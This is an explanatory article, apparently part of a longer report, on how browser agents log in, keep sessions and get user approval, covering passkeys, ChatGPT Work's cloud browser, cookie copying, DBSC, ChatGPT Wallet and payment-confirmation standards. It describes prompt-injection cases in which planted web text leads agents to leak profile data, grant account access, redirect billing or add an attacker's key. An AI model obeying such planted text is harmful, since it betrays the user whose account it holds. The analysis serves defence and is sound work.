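The same protection also hinders legitimate remote browsers. Suppose the grocery shop asks for a passkey that the user keeps on her laptop. The shop's page is open in a data centre, but the fingerprint reader is on her desk, so the remote service would have to forward the request to her.

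Kumar, Dixon and Jamal, in *WebAuthn remoteClientDataJSON Extension*, explain why this fails by default when the user views a remote computer through a web page. Her local browser receives the request from the viewing page and records that page's origin in the file. The laptop then signs a hash of this file. The remote computer had prepared a different file containing the shop's origin, so the signature doesn't match and the login fails.

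To log in on another computer with a passkey stored on her phone, the user scans a QR code on that computer's screen, and the two devices also make contact over Bluetooth. Thales' *Hybrid transport* explains that the Bluetooth step ensures the devices are near each other, and Corbado's *Login via Mobile Device (Cross-Device Authentication)* lists Bluetooth on both devices as a requirement. A browser in a data centre is too far from her phone, so scanning a QR code shown in that browser should not work. The Bluetooth check also protects her from an attacker who shows her a login code from a distant computer.

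Some remote browsers do support local passkeys after special setup. In WorkSpaces Secure Browser, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to companies, users can authenticate with a security key or fingerprint reader on their own device, according to AWS's *Enabling WebAuthn redirection support in Amazon WorkSpaces Secure Browser*. They need a recent version of Chrome or Edge, and an administrator has to change one setting in the service and another in the browser on each user's device.

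The second setting places considerable trust in the remote service. Microsoft's *Allowed Origins for Proxied WebAuthn Requests from Remote Desktop Applications* explains that services on the list can request passkeys for websites they could not normally claim to represent. Administrators must list each service by its exact address. Kreichgauer (2025) wrote in June that Chrome had long restricted the feature to Google's internal use and had only recently opened it to other companies.

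Kumar and colleagues propose a more reliable version, in which an authorized service forwards the remote computer's file and the local browser leaves it unchanged. The working group merged the proposal into its draft standard in April 2026, as akshayku (2026) announced in *Merged Pull Request*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that no released browser supported it as of July.

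If agent providers adopted this proposal, users could again log in with passkeys, which resist phishing. But users would have to trust the provider, because the local browser would no longer check that the passkey belonged to the website. The proposal therefore requires separate authorization for each service and forbids a single setting that authorizes all of them.

Forwarding would not show the user why the website requested her fingerprint. A misled agent could open a re-authentication page for its own purposes, and the real site would then send her a genuine request. Kumar and colleagues say browsers should make clear that a remote website is using the passkey, but nobody has yet defined what that notice will look like.

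### What people use instead of a passkey

OpenAI did not describe any passkey forwarding for Operator. Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers for automation, tells developers in *Website authentication* that automated sessions do not support the interactions passkeys need. It recommends suppressing the passkey prompt and looking for an option such as "Sign in with password".

In *What are passkeys for AI agents*, Notte, another cloud-browser company, similarly recommends using a password and a second factor where the website offers them. Otherwise, a person can use the passkey once to set up a browser profile for the agent to use.

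Browserbase lets a person take over the remote browser to provide codes or other second factors. It also suggests turning off two-step verification for internal tools, or creating an app password, which lets software log in without the second step. Both of these options are convenient, but they mean that no person has to take part in any later login.

A user with a passkey may have to type a password into a streamed image of Operator's remote browser, where a fake page is hardest to recognise. If the website offers no alternative to the passkey, the user can't log in for the agent by taking control, and has to do the task without it. This is inconvenient when the task is ordering groceries, but it may be the right result when the task involves a company's cloud console.

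Browserbase's sample code suppresses the prompt by adding a software authenticator to the remote browser and setting it to report that a user is present and verified. The authenticator holds none of the user's existing passkeys, so it can't log in with them. But if an agent registered a new passkey on it, the website might later receive a report that a user was verified when nobody had touched a device. A website that relies on user verification should therefore restrict who can add a passkey and on what kind of device.

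### The same handover in Cloudflare's cloud browser

Browser Run, a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lets developers' programs control remote browsers and lets a person take over. In the 2026 version, described in Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, the developer's program determines when to involve a person.

When the program reaches a login page, it requests a link to a live view of the browser and sends it to someone with instructions. That person opens the link, logs in and selects "Done" or "Failed". The program then continues with the logged-in session. The link lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most. Developers can also set a limit of up to 30 minutes on how long the program waits for the person; otherwise, it waits indefinitely.

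Cloudflare's sample code gives a person instructions that mention only logging in with GitHub credentials. The person selects "Done" to report that she has logged in, and the program then opens the GitHub profile settings. Neither Cloudflare nor GitHub treats "Done" as approval of what the program does next.

Cloudflare recommends specific instructions, such as asking a person to review a shopping cart before checkout. This makes the confirmation better because the person knows what she is approving, although the shop still doesn't enforce the confirmation.

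The person who logs in does not have to be the one who started the task. Cloudflare suggests sending the link by email or Slack, so an employee may receive an unexpected message with a link to a login page and a request to enter her password. Companies teach their staff to treat such messages as phishing. It would be safer to show the request inside a company tool that she opens herself, with the website's address and the purpose of the login next to the live view.

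## Persistent sign-ins in ChatGPT Work's cloud browser

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026, has a remote browser like Operator's. At first this cloud browser could not log in to anything. OpenAI told users in July that it worked only on public pages and did not accept credentials, use password managers or complete payments. The browser stopped if a task needed any of these. It could save cookies, but they did not let it browse as a logged-in user.

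This restriction was stricter than Atlas's logged-out mode, where the user could still approve a login. Even so, a misled agent could have sent out private details from apps she had connected to ChatGPT. The restriction also ruled out much of the work people want to delegate.

On 25 August, Plus and Pro subscribers got a browser that could sign in to websites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI suggested filling in passport renewal forms and checking the cost of an X-ray through an insurer's portal, whereas in July it had suggested tasks such as checking restaurant availability.

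### From the login page to a logged-in session

OpenAI describes the sign-in as follows.

1. ChatGPT reaches a supported sign-in page and pauses. A separate review model checks the request, and where the user's information will go, for signs of phishing or deception.
2. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the sign-in form. She can also inspect the live website before she continues.
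3. She enters her username and password in a secure form, along with any security code the site wants. They go directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model cannot see the username or password and that ChatGPT does not store them.
4. The website accepts the login, and ChatGPT resumes the task in the logged-in session.

In Operator, the user had to judge a login page from a streamed picture. ChatGPT Work shows her the address and has a second model check the destination, which should make a fake page easier to catch. But OpenAI publishes no detection rate for the review model, and the user still has to know which address is right. OpenAI describes the check only for sign-in requests, so if ChatGPT gets stuck and the user takes over the browser, she may have to judge the page herself, as Operator's users did.

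The cloud browser now supports password managers, but OpenAI does not explain how they match a saved login to a website open on a remote computer. If they recognise only ChatGPT's address, they cannot protect the user against fake sites, just as they could not in Operator.

### Trying it the day after launch

MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports mixed results from a trial the day after launch. The reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites' security measures blocked the login. At other times ChatGPT prompted him to take over, but the interface was frozen or the login panel did not appear.

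The iPhone worked better. On a site with a simple username and password, a form appeared, the login succeeded and the agent answered questions about the account. On Apple's dashboard for affiliate links, he had to take over to solve a CAPTCHA, and succeeded after several challenges. The agent then collected and analysed the data he had asked for.

This was one person's experience with a new feature, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the problems since. The failed logins were harmless because the agent remained logged out. But when logging in takes several attempts, people have a good reason to stay logged in.

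### A login that outlasts the task

OpenAI says a sign-in persists for future tasks until it expires, so the user does not need to sign in each time. The expiry time depends on the website and can be minutes for a bank or weeks for a shop. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of browser-agent security, calls remote agents that preserve logins in this way "semi-stateful" and gives Operator as an example. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argues that the remaining risk is the session, not the password.

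After logging in on the iPhone, the MacStories reviewer could use the same two sites through ChatGPT on his Mac. The logins therefore seem to be tied to the user's ChatGPT account rather than to a device, which makes the account more valuable to a thief. Someone who broke into it could ask the agent to work on any site where the user was still logged in, and ChatGPT would send its confirmation requests to the thief. Since September, users have been able to review recent sign-ins to their OpenAI account, but that helps only after a break-in.

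The cloud browser also keeps working after the user closes her computer or turns off her phone, but it pauses if it needs information, a login or a confirmation. On the day OpenAI introduced sign-in, it also let Plus and Pro users set up tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a GitHub pull request changes.

OpenAI does not say whether those tasks can use the cloud browser's logins. They probably can if the user's instructions call for a website, because ChatGPT chooses when to use the browser. A stranger could then start a logged-in agent by sending an email, whereas with an ordinary request the user decides when the agent starts. The email would also be among the first things the agent read.

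A user can end a session by clearing the cookies for one site or for all sites in ChatGPT's settings. Many sites also list an account's active sessions and let the owner end them individually, so Notebookcheck's claim that the user cannot sign the agent out from the website is too general. Ending the session on the site can be the better choice if the user suspects that someone has copied the cookie, because clearing it in ChatGPT deletes only ChatGPT's copy.

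Few people will do either after every task. When Operator came out, Willison (2025) recommended starting a fresh session for each task and wiping the session immediately after a payment. A month later he wrote that it was easy to forget to erase the cookies. OpenAI could clear a login when the task ends unless the user chooses to keep it.

### Permission to visit a site and approval of an action

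By default, ChatGPT asks users before it visits a new website. They can instead let it review addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or they can allow every website, which OpenAI does not recommend. A choice to allow or block a particular site overrides the general setting.

OpenAI treats this permission separately from confirmation of consequential actions. A user who has allowed an airline's site should still get a confirmation request in the chat before ChatGPT books a flight there. Signing in is another separate step and has a different effect.

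| What the user does | What she authorizes | Who enforces it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows a website in the settings | ChatGPT may visit the site | OpenAI's software | Until she changes the setting |
| Signs in | Anything an ordinary session may do there | The website | Until the session expires or she clears it |
| Re-authenticates | Usually every action on the site's sensitive list | The website | The elevation window |
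| Confirms an action in the chat | The booking, payment or other step in question | OpenAI's software | That action |

Suppose a user signs in to her electricity supplier on Tuesday so that ChatGPT can compare plans, a task OpenAI suggests. On Friday she asks it to look up last month's bill, and it can reuse Tuesday's session without anyone signing in again. If ChatGPT misunderstands her and starts to switch her to another plan, only a question to her in the chat could prevent the switch, unless the supplier requires re-authentication first. Her sign-in authorized a session, unlike an approval in ChatGPT Wallet, which covers a single purchase.

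*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested what can happen when a website relies on the session alone. It ran an open-source browser agent with one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The test sites treated every request as coming from a logged-in user and did not ask for re-authentication. Text planted on a page misled the agents into approving an outside app's access to the account or having the account's billing notifications sent to an outside address.

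The agents did this in all 73 attack runs, although the user's task had not named the app or the address. When the researcher replaced the planted text with harmless text, none of the 92 runs led to such a request. Only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told explicitly that the user's task alone could authorize access, and it still approved the app's access in seven of ten attacks.

A check at the service worked much better. Before the agent started, the service received a record of the access the task authorized, and it rejected any request that did not match that record. The check stopped all 70 attacks Hossen tested it on and allowed every request the task had named.

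The agents had no confirmation step like OpenAI's, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT's cloud browser would fail. They do show how important that step is when a website requires only a logged-in session before it carries out an action. Clearing the cookies afterwards would not withdraw access that the agent had already granted, as with the access key in the running example.

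### Whether the elevation persists too

Signing in may also elevate the session, depending on the website. Some sites check how recently the user proved her identity, so a fresh login may be enough. Others require separate re-authentication even a minute after login. OpenAI's software cannot change these rules, but by keeping the cookie, it keeps whatever privileges the site currently attaches to that session.

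Suppose the code-hosting service in the running example elevates every new login for a fixed two hours. The user signs in through ChatGPT at 10:00 to get her summary of comments and closes her laptop at 10:20. At 11:30, when she is no longer watching, the agent reads the comment with the injected instruction to add an access key. If ChatGPT doesn't recognise this step as consequential, the service adds the key, because the session is still elevated for another 30 minutes.

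If the agent reads the comment the next morning instead, the cookie may still be valid, but the elevation has expired. The service requires re-authentication, so ChatGPT has to pause until she responds. If she re-authenticates, the remote session is elevated again, and any other task that uses it before the elevation expires also has elevated access.

If the elevation window is fixed, the login may last for weeks but the elevation for only two hours. If the window renews with activity, an hourly scheduled task could keep the elevation active overnight. Clearing the site's cookies after the task removes both the agent's login and its elevation.

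### Rehberger's demonstration with Operator

In February 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger gave an early demonstration of the risk of persistent logins using Operator, which also kept cookies between sessions by default. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, he showed that a malicious page could trick the agent into disclosing private profile data from sites where the user was still logged in, including an email address from the forum Hacker News and a home address and phone number from Booking.com.

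Rehberger had reported the problem to OpenAI about three weeks before he published. The demonstrations kept working for roughly two more weeks, then stopped. He did not know what OpenAI had changed and thought it very likely that attackers could find other ways.

Re-authentication would probably not have prevented the leak, because websites seldom ask for it before showing users their own profiles. Operator's confirmations did not prevent it either. The user would have been safer logged out of the sites the task didn't need. Rehberger advised against giving Operator access to sensitive sites such as a primary email account. He added that OpenAI's staff could technically have access to the session cookies, because the sessions ran on the company's computers.

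He also asked whether websites should be able to keep even well-meaning AI agents out of sensitive pages, and suggested that agents might identify themselves.

### How a website can recognize the cloud browser

The cloud browser now identifies itself in a way that outsiders cannot easily fake. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, it uses Web Bot Auth to add a cryptographic signature to each request and name chatgpt.com as the signer. The website, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches OpenAI's public key and checks the signature.

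In August 2025, Willison noticed such signatures on requests from the older ChatGPT agent. The one he published covered the website's name, the type of request and the page, and was valid for an hour.

OpenAI's instructions are meant to help websites admit the browser, which bot filters might otherwise block. Websites can also use the same signature to apply stricter rules to it. Lee's *The age of agents*, which introduced Cloudflare's "signed agents" category, promised that business customers would be able to set security rules for the whole group. AWS, which offers signing for its own remote browser, warns that site owners may still block, monitor or slow down signed agents. It also notes that Web Bot Auth is a draft that may change.

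A code-hosting service could use the signature to let the agent read comments but never treat a login as enough to elevate its session. It could also require a new check for every sensitive action. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) proposes a related system in which users set limits for their agents, and the website uses those limits to decide what an agent can see and how long its session lasts. When the session expires, the agent must authenticate again with its own cryptographic key, so a website that wants a person to take part would have to require that separately.

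The signature shows which browser sent a request but not who was operating it. When a user takes over the cloud browser, her clicks presumably produce signed requests too. A website could therefore apply stricter rules to the whole remote session but could not use the signature as evidence that a person performed a particular step.

### Why local agents are harder to recognize

A website usually cannot do the same with a local agent. Signing is voluntary, and not every agent does it. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) explain in *FP-Agent* that local agents use the person's own internet connection and a browser that describes itself in generic terms. Cirlig and Abu Daula (2025) likewise found in *ChatGPT Atlas vs Perplexity Comet* that both browsers looked almost identical to Chrome in basic checks. They work for HUMAN, which sells agent detection, but they gave concrete examples of the small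 remaining differences, such as the list of text-to-speech voices.

An agent's behaviour reveals more than its browser's technical characteristics do. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Many of the agents pasted text or typed far faster than people, and they scrolled in jumps. A classifier using only this behaviour separated the agents from people and from one another almost perfectly, while one using only technical characteristics often confused three of the agents with one another. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents, and the researchers' own system caught all of them.

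That is promising, but a website would need to detect a change of operator mid-session. In the local example, a person re-authenticates at 10:00 and an agent submits a form in the same browser at 10:25. In the experiment, however, each visit came entirely from a person or entirely from an agent. A website might still detect the change, since the researchers report that short stretches of behaviour are enough for real-time detection. But agents could become harder to spot. Claude switched from filling in fields directly to simulated typing when instructed to, although it still typed much too fast for a person.

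Makers of local agents could have them sign their requests. Cloudflare's first group of signed agents included Goose, an open-source agent designed to run locally, although Lee describes the group as agents with remote browsers. For now, websites can single out and restrict an agent with its own cookie store much more easily than one that shares the user's elevated sessions.

### Copying cookies into a remote browser

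Some services copy a user's existing logins to a remote browser. Browser Use's *How to Authenticate AI Web Agents* describes "cookie syncing", which copies cookies from the user's browser to the agent's so that websites treat the agent as the user. Browser Use can sync a whole Chrome profile, and it says Browserbase has a similar tool that can copy only the cookies for chosen sites. The user doesn't have to log in to each account separately, and so avoids the kind of login page that the MacStories reviewer could not get past.

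Copying cookies to a remote browser removes the separation that otherwise protects the user. If she re-authenticates on the code-hosting service at 10:00 in her own browser and copies her cookies to the remote one at 10:10, the service treats both browsers as the same session. The remote agent can then add a key at 10:25 without having signed in.

Her session and the agent's copy can stay linked after the copying. If she re-authenticates in her own browser at 15:00 for some other purpose, she may also elevate the agent's copy. Some sites replace the session cookie at re-authentication and cancel the old one, which would sign the agent out.

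### What device-bound credentials would change

Device-bound session credentials (DBSC) would make most of these copies useless. Rubery explains the steps in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*.

1. When the user logs in, the website asks her browser to register the session. The browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key in the computer's security chip and sends the public key to the website.
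2. The website issues a cookie that expires soon.
3. When the cookie is about to expire, Chrome asks for a new one. The website can respond with a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer, and it issues the new cookie if the answer is correct.

A copied cookie works on another computer until it expires, but that computer cannot renew it. If the code-hosting service's cookies lasted ten minutes, those the user copied at 10:10 would stop working by 10:20. At 10:25 the remote agent would no longer be logged in, even though her own session was elevated until 12:00. An agent that acted before the cookies expired could still have used the elevation.

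Google developed the technique to stop malware from stealing sessions, but it creates the same obstacle for users who copy their own cookies for convenience, because it works regardless of why a cookie was copied.

The protection is far from universal. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced in April that it was publicly available in Chrome 146 on Windows, with macOS to follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) reports that the protection has been on by default on Windows since 28 May for users of Google Workspace, the company's office suite. Other websites have to add support themselves.

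A website can also weaken the scheme by continuing to issue a long-lived cookie. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that Chrome falls back on such a cookie if, for example, the security chip is busy or the website's renewal service is unreachable. This prevents a technical fault from locking the user out. But if the website accepts the long-lived cookie on its own, a copy of it may work on another computer.

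Device binding does not stop the agent from using a session that the user opens through ChatGPT's sign-in form. The website creates that session in the cloud browser, so any key it tied the session to would be on OpenAI's computer, where the agent works.

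## Approving one action at a time, as in ChatGPT Wallet

Signing in to a website through ChatGPT Work's cloud browser authorizes a whole session. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026, instead requires the user to approve each payment with her face or fingerprint. It works inside dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents. Once the user has saved a card, her dot can shop for a sweater or book a hotel.

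Per-action approval is safer than agent-side confirmation only if something outside the agent blocks the action until the user approves it, then checks that the action matches the approval. OpenAI has explained how the user approves a purchase, but not who checks that the charge matches what the user approved. Existing standards for passkeys and payments show how a service could both block and check actions, including actions other than payments.

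### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

A purchase goes through these steps.

1. The dot finds the product and prepares the checkout.
2. The user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino-language edition of its release notes.
3. She authorizes the purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition.
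4. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains. OpenAI built Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.
5. The dot pays with the substitute number, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the dot nor the merchant receives the real number.

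According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the network issues the token only after the user approves. A misled agent that didn't ask for approval would therefore have no card number to enter.

However, Wallet can protect only the cards saved in it. Many shops keep a customer's card on file, and an agent logged in to such a shop could presumably order with that card without passing Wallet's fingerprint check. The user would then depend on a confirmation request in the chat or a check by the shop.

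OpenAI is gradually releasing Wallet to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who have an eligible US-issued card and a US billing address. It warns that some websites may not support purchases by agents and that approving a purchase does not by itself confirm the order. Help Net Security adds that fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases because they look automated.

### Who checks the charge against the approval

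Suppose the user approves the purchase of a $60 sweater, but the shop charges $160, or a misled agent enters the substitute card number (the token) at a different shop. If the payment network had tied the token to the merchant and the amount, it would decline either charge. If the token only hid the real card number, either charge might go through, and the user would have to dispute it afterwards.

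OpenAI's release note does not say which of these would happen. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* calls the token single-use, which OpenAI's note does not confirm. Even a single-use token could pay the wrong amount. The Paypers reports that banks and networks continue to evaluate transactions, but that could mean only their usual fraud checks. Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorized, which should help her in a dispute. The record can prevent a wrong charge only if somebody compares it with the charge before the payment goes through.

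OpenAI was more specific about Instant Checkout, an earlier feature for buying from Etsy sellers within ChatGPT. The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut* reported that, as a safeguard, payment tokens were authorized only for specific amounts and merchants. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how OpenAI shares payment details directly with the merchant or its payment provider. Wallet's tokens have to work in ordinary checkout forms, where OpenAI may have no direct connection to the merchant or its payment provider. The card networks could still enforce the same limits, and may already do so.

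American Express has published a design for this kind of check, called Intent Intelligence. The customer approves instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, these instructions set the scope of the card credential that the agent receives. The card issuer gets the instructions before the agent buys anything, so it can compare them with the purchase. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers* (2026) reported in October that the framework had no live integrations. Wallet is the first integration of the wider American Express programme that includes the framework, but OpenAI's note doesn't say whether Wallet uses Intent Intelligence.

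Even with a limit on merchant and amount, the agent might buy the wrong size of sweater from the right shop at the approved price. American Express plans a separate service for sharing the contents of the cart, which could help the issuer catch such mistakes. Limiting the amount helps with overspending, which concerned 60 percent of respondents in an August survey cited by ABC Money, but not with agents buying the wrong item, which worried 58 percent.

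American Express also promises to protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent errors in the future, if a registered agent has sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. It may reject claims that depend on subjective words such as "best" or "really nice". Customers often use such words, but a bank cannot check a purchase against an instruction with no testable terms.

### What a passkey signature proves

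Other services could get approval with a passkey, which already makes the user's device sign the website's random challenge and the page's origin. The Web Authentication (WebAuthn) standard calls these details the client data. The client data also includes a field for the type of operation, and Microsoft's software for websites follows the standard in including it.

The user's device adds its own data, including a hash of the website's identifier and two yes-or-no flags. The user presence flag means that someone responded, for example by touching a security key. The user verification flag means that the device also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN. The device then signs both sets of data with the private key:

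signature = Sign(private key, device data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The symbol ‖ means the two pieces are joined end to end, and the SHA-256 function produces the hash. The website checks the flags as well as the signature and the client data.

The server expects a different challenge each time, so an attacker cannot reuse an old signature. The origin ties the signature to one site, although a company can let several of its own domains share a passkey by publishing a list of them, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

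A website that wants evidence of user verification has to request it. According to W3C, the default setting is "preferred", so a device that can't check a fingerprint or PIN may still respond with proof of presence alone. For a sensitive action, the website should set user verification to "required" and reject any response without the user-verified flag.

None of this identifies the action the user is approving. In W3C's login example, the user's phone shows her the available accounts and some information about the requesting site. She gives her fingerprint, and the server does whatever it normally does after a login, such as setting cookies. If the site sends the same kind of request for changing her email address and for adding an access key, the two signatures have the same form. cnlab's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a German-language presentation, warns that somebody could misuse a payment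 confirmation as a login, or the reverse.

The signature works only once, because each request has a new challenge. The elevation window exists because the server elevates the whole session after verifying that signature. A service could therefore keep its users' passkeys and change only what it does after a successful check.

### Payments that name the amount and the payee

Banks in the European Union already have to connect a customer's authentication to a particular payment. This requirement, called dynamic linking, comes from the technical standards under the EU's second Payment Services Directive. *Dynamic Linking with Passkeys* (Delitz, 2024) explains that the authentication code must be unique to the amount and the payee, and that changing either one invalidates the code. If the rule applied to the sweater, a code for paying $60 to one shop could not authorize a payment of $160 or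 a payment to another shop.

A bank that used ordinary passkeys for this would have to put the payment details in the challenge. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) calls that a misuse of the challenge, which is meant to prevent replay. The details also have no standard format, and nothing guarantees that the user sees them. Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) is an extension of WebAuthn designed to solve these problems.

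1. The shop tells the customer's bank about the payment, and the bank returns a challenge and the identifiers of her passkeys.
2. The shop asks the browser to confirm the payment. In W3C's example, it is for $5.00 to "Merchant Shop" with a card from "FancyBank".
3. The browser shows these details in its own window, which a malicious website cannot bypass.
4. The customer agrees and authenticates. Her device signs a file that contains the payment details as well as the challenge.
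5. The shop sends the signed reply to the bank, which checks it before authorizing the payment.

The bank can compare the charge with what the browser showed the customer, so an agent could not get her signature for $5 and use it for $500. It could still prepare the wrong payment and ask her to confirm it.

SPC is still a draft, and W3C requires two independent implementations before it can advance. Delitz lists only Chrome and Edge as supporting it. Its format covers only payments and has no field for an access key, so a code-hosting service would have to build something similar itself.

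### Why asking for a recent login leaves a window

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), also known as RFC 9470, defines a more general way to require re-authentication in OAuth, a set of standards that lets apps use a service on a person's behalf. An app sends a request with its access token, the credential it received when the user logged in. If the user's authentication is too old or too weak for the request, the service rejects it and specifies a maximum age in seconds or a stronger method. The app then sends the user to the login server to authenticate again, receives a new token, and repeats the request.

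This is useful because each service can set stricter requirements for its more dangerous actions. But suppose the code-hosting service allows a key to be added if the user has authenticated for any reason in the last 30 minutes. The user re-authenticated at 10:00 to change her email address, so the service accepts the agent's request to add a key at 10:25.

With a five-minute limit, the same request would fail and she would have to authenticate again. If she did so at 10:25, the service would accept other requests of the same kind until 10:30, long enough for an agent to submit several forms. A shorter limit reduces the risk but does not tie her authentication to the key. Even if the service required a new login for every request, an ordinary login prompt would not show her what the request was.

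Another OAuth standard, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), lets an app describe the exact permission it wants, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain account. A service could use both standards to make the user authenticate again and show her what she is authorizing. It would also have to limit the token to a single use, because a token can otherwise work until it expires.

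### The access key at 10:25, approved by name

Suppose the code-hosting service no longer accepts an elevated session for adding a key. Instead, it sends a request to an app on the user's phone, where she has a passkey. At 10:25 the misled agent enters the attacker's key on the settings page and submits the form.

1. The service saves the request without carrying it out. It records the key, the account and the access the key would give.
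2. It creates a random challenge that expires in five minutes and stores it with that request.
3. The app on her phone shows a message such as "Add a new key that can read and change all your code?", along with the key's name and the browser session that asked for it.
4. If she approves, her phone checks her fingerprint and signs the challenge.
5. The service verifies the signature and the user verification flag. It adds the key it saved at 10:25 and cancels the challenge.

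She asked only for a summary of comments, so she has a good reason to refuse. If she approves anyway, the attacker gets one key. Creating another key at 10:40 or changing her email address would each need a separate approval.

The service has to add the saved key, not whatever the browser sends after the approval. Otherwise the agent could show her one key and submit another. The signature does not include the key, so the service relies on its own record of which request the challenge belongs to. That record is enough to enforce the approval, but in a dispute it would be weaker evidence than SPC, where the signed file includes the details.

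The result is the same for local and remote agents. When someone tries to add a key, the service ignores the elevation, whether she elevated the local agent's session at 10:00 or the remote agent's session during a takeover at 10:10. If the remote session isn't elevated, she gets the same message on her phone, and approving it doesn't elevate the session. She also doesn't need to use a passkey through the remote browser, which often fails.

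The service has to protect every other way of getting the same result. If an elevated session were enough to register a new phone, a misled agent could register the attacker's phone, and the attacker could then approve the key. Adding an approval device should therefore require approval on an existing one. The service also shouldn't accept an emailed code as a fallback.

| Check | What the person's act names | How long it counts | What enforces it |
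|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey login or re-authentication | The website | As long as the website chooses | The website |
| RFC 9470 with a maximum age | The service and the required login | Until the maximum age passes | The service |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Payee, amount and card | One payment | The bank |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Merchant, items, total and card | One purchase, according to OpenAI | The network issues a token after approval, but OpenAI does not say who checks the charge |
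| Phone approval in the example | One key and its access | One addition | The code-hosting service |

### Whether people read what they approve

Approving one action at a time depends on the user noticing when a request is wrong. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure does not show that users were careless. But people who approve almost every request get little practice at refusing one.

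Browser warnings give better evidence, because the browser shows them only when it suspects a problem. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million of them in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through about 70 percent of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. In both browsers, people clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. The rates vary so much that the kind of warning and its design probably matter.

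Attackers can also wear people down with repeated approval requests. In 2022 an attacker with an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request. The contractor eventually accepted one. A misled agent could do the same by resubmitting the key after every refusal. The service could prevent this by blocking new keys from that session for a day after the user refuses one.

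None of these cases includes a measurement of how carefully people read a named action before approving it with a fingerprint. But even if users refused only one malicious key in four, approving each action would still be safer than an elevated session, which accepts every key without a prompt. Most people also rarely see a request to add a key, so it should attract more attention than a prompt that appears every few minutes.

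The service's approval message should also describe what the key allows, because an attacker can name the key "automated tests" and few people can recognise a key from its string of characters. A user who never asked for a key could then spot the attack. If she did ask for one and the agent substituted the attacker's, the message would look right. She would have to compare the two keys, or add the key herself from the computer that will use it.

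### Work that continues while the user is away

Frequent approvals would make an overnight agent much less useful. If a cloud-browser task needs approval at 03:00, it has to wait until the user wakes up, and a request that expires after five minutes would lapse before she saw it. The service could keep the request for longer and create a new challenge when she opens it. That works for an access key but less well for concert tickets, which may sell out while the request is waiting.

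For convenience, EU payment rules let banks skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, until the exempt payments total €100 or the customer has made five in a row. A code-hosting service could similarly let an agent view webhooks every hour without asking, since viewing them does far less harm than adding a key.

Users could also approve some actions in advance. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that OpenAI plans to let them set spending limits, product categories and time periods, but that the first release doesn't include these controls. Business Today, however, describes spending limits as already available. A rule such as "up to $80 of groceries from this shop each week" would approve purchases without specifying each one, but it is still much narrower than an elevated session, because a misled agent could spend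 at most $80 a week on groceries at that shop.

That protection requires someone other than the agent to enforce the limit. Hossen's experiment, in which the service checked each request, suggests that this can work outside payments. The hard part is writing the rule. A user can easily set a grocery budget but may not know in advance which permissions a complicated task on a cloud console will need.

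### Sites without such a check, and devices that lie

A payment network is unusually well placed to enforce an approval because it handles payments for a huge number of shops. *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (Global News, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT could potentially buy from any vendor that accepts Visa. Access keys, email settings and administrator accounts have no such shared system, so each website has to add its own check, and many offer only a password prompt or an elevation window.

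Website operators would have to pay for that work and risk annoying their customers. They therefore have good reason to start with the few actions that let an attacker keep or extend access, such as adding a key or changing the recovery email, and to leave out actions like editing a profile picture.

Malware on the user's device could defeat a named approval by showing her one action and obtaining her signature for another. Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) stops a malicious website from bypassing the browser's payment window, but it cannot guarantee what a compromised browser displays. W3C describes browser-bound keys, which stay on one device and add a second signature over the payment details. These keys help a bank recognise the device, but a compromised device could also use them to sign false details.

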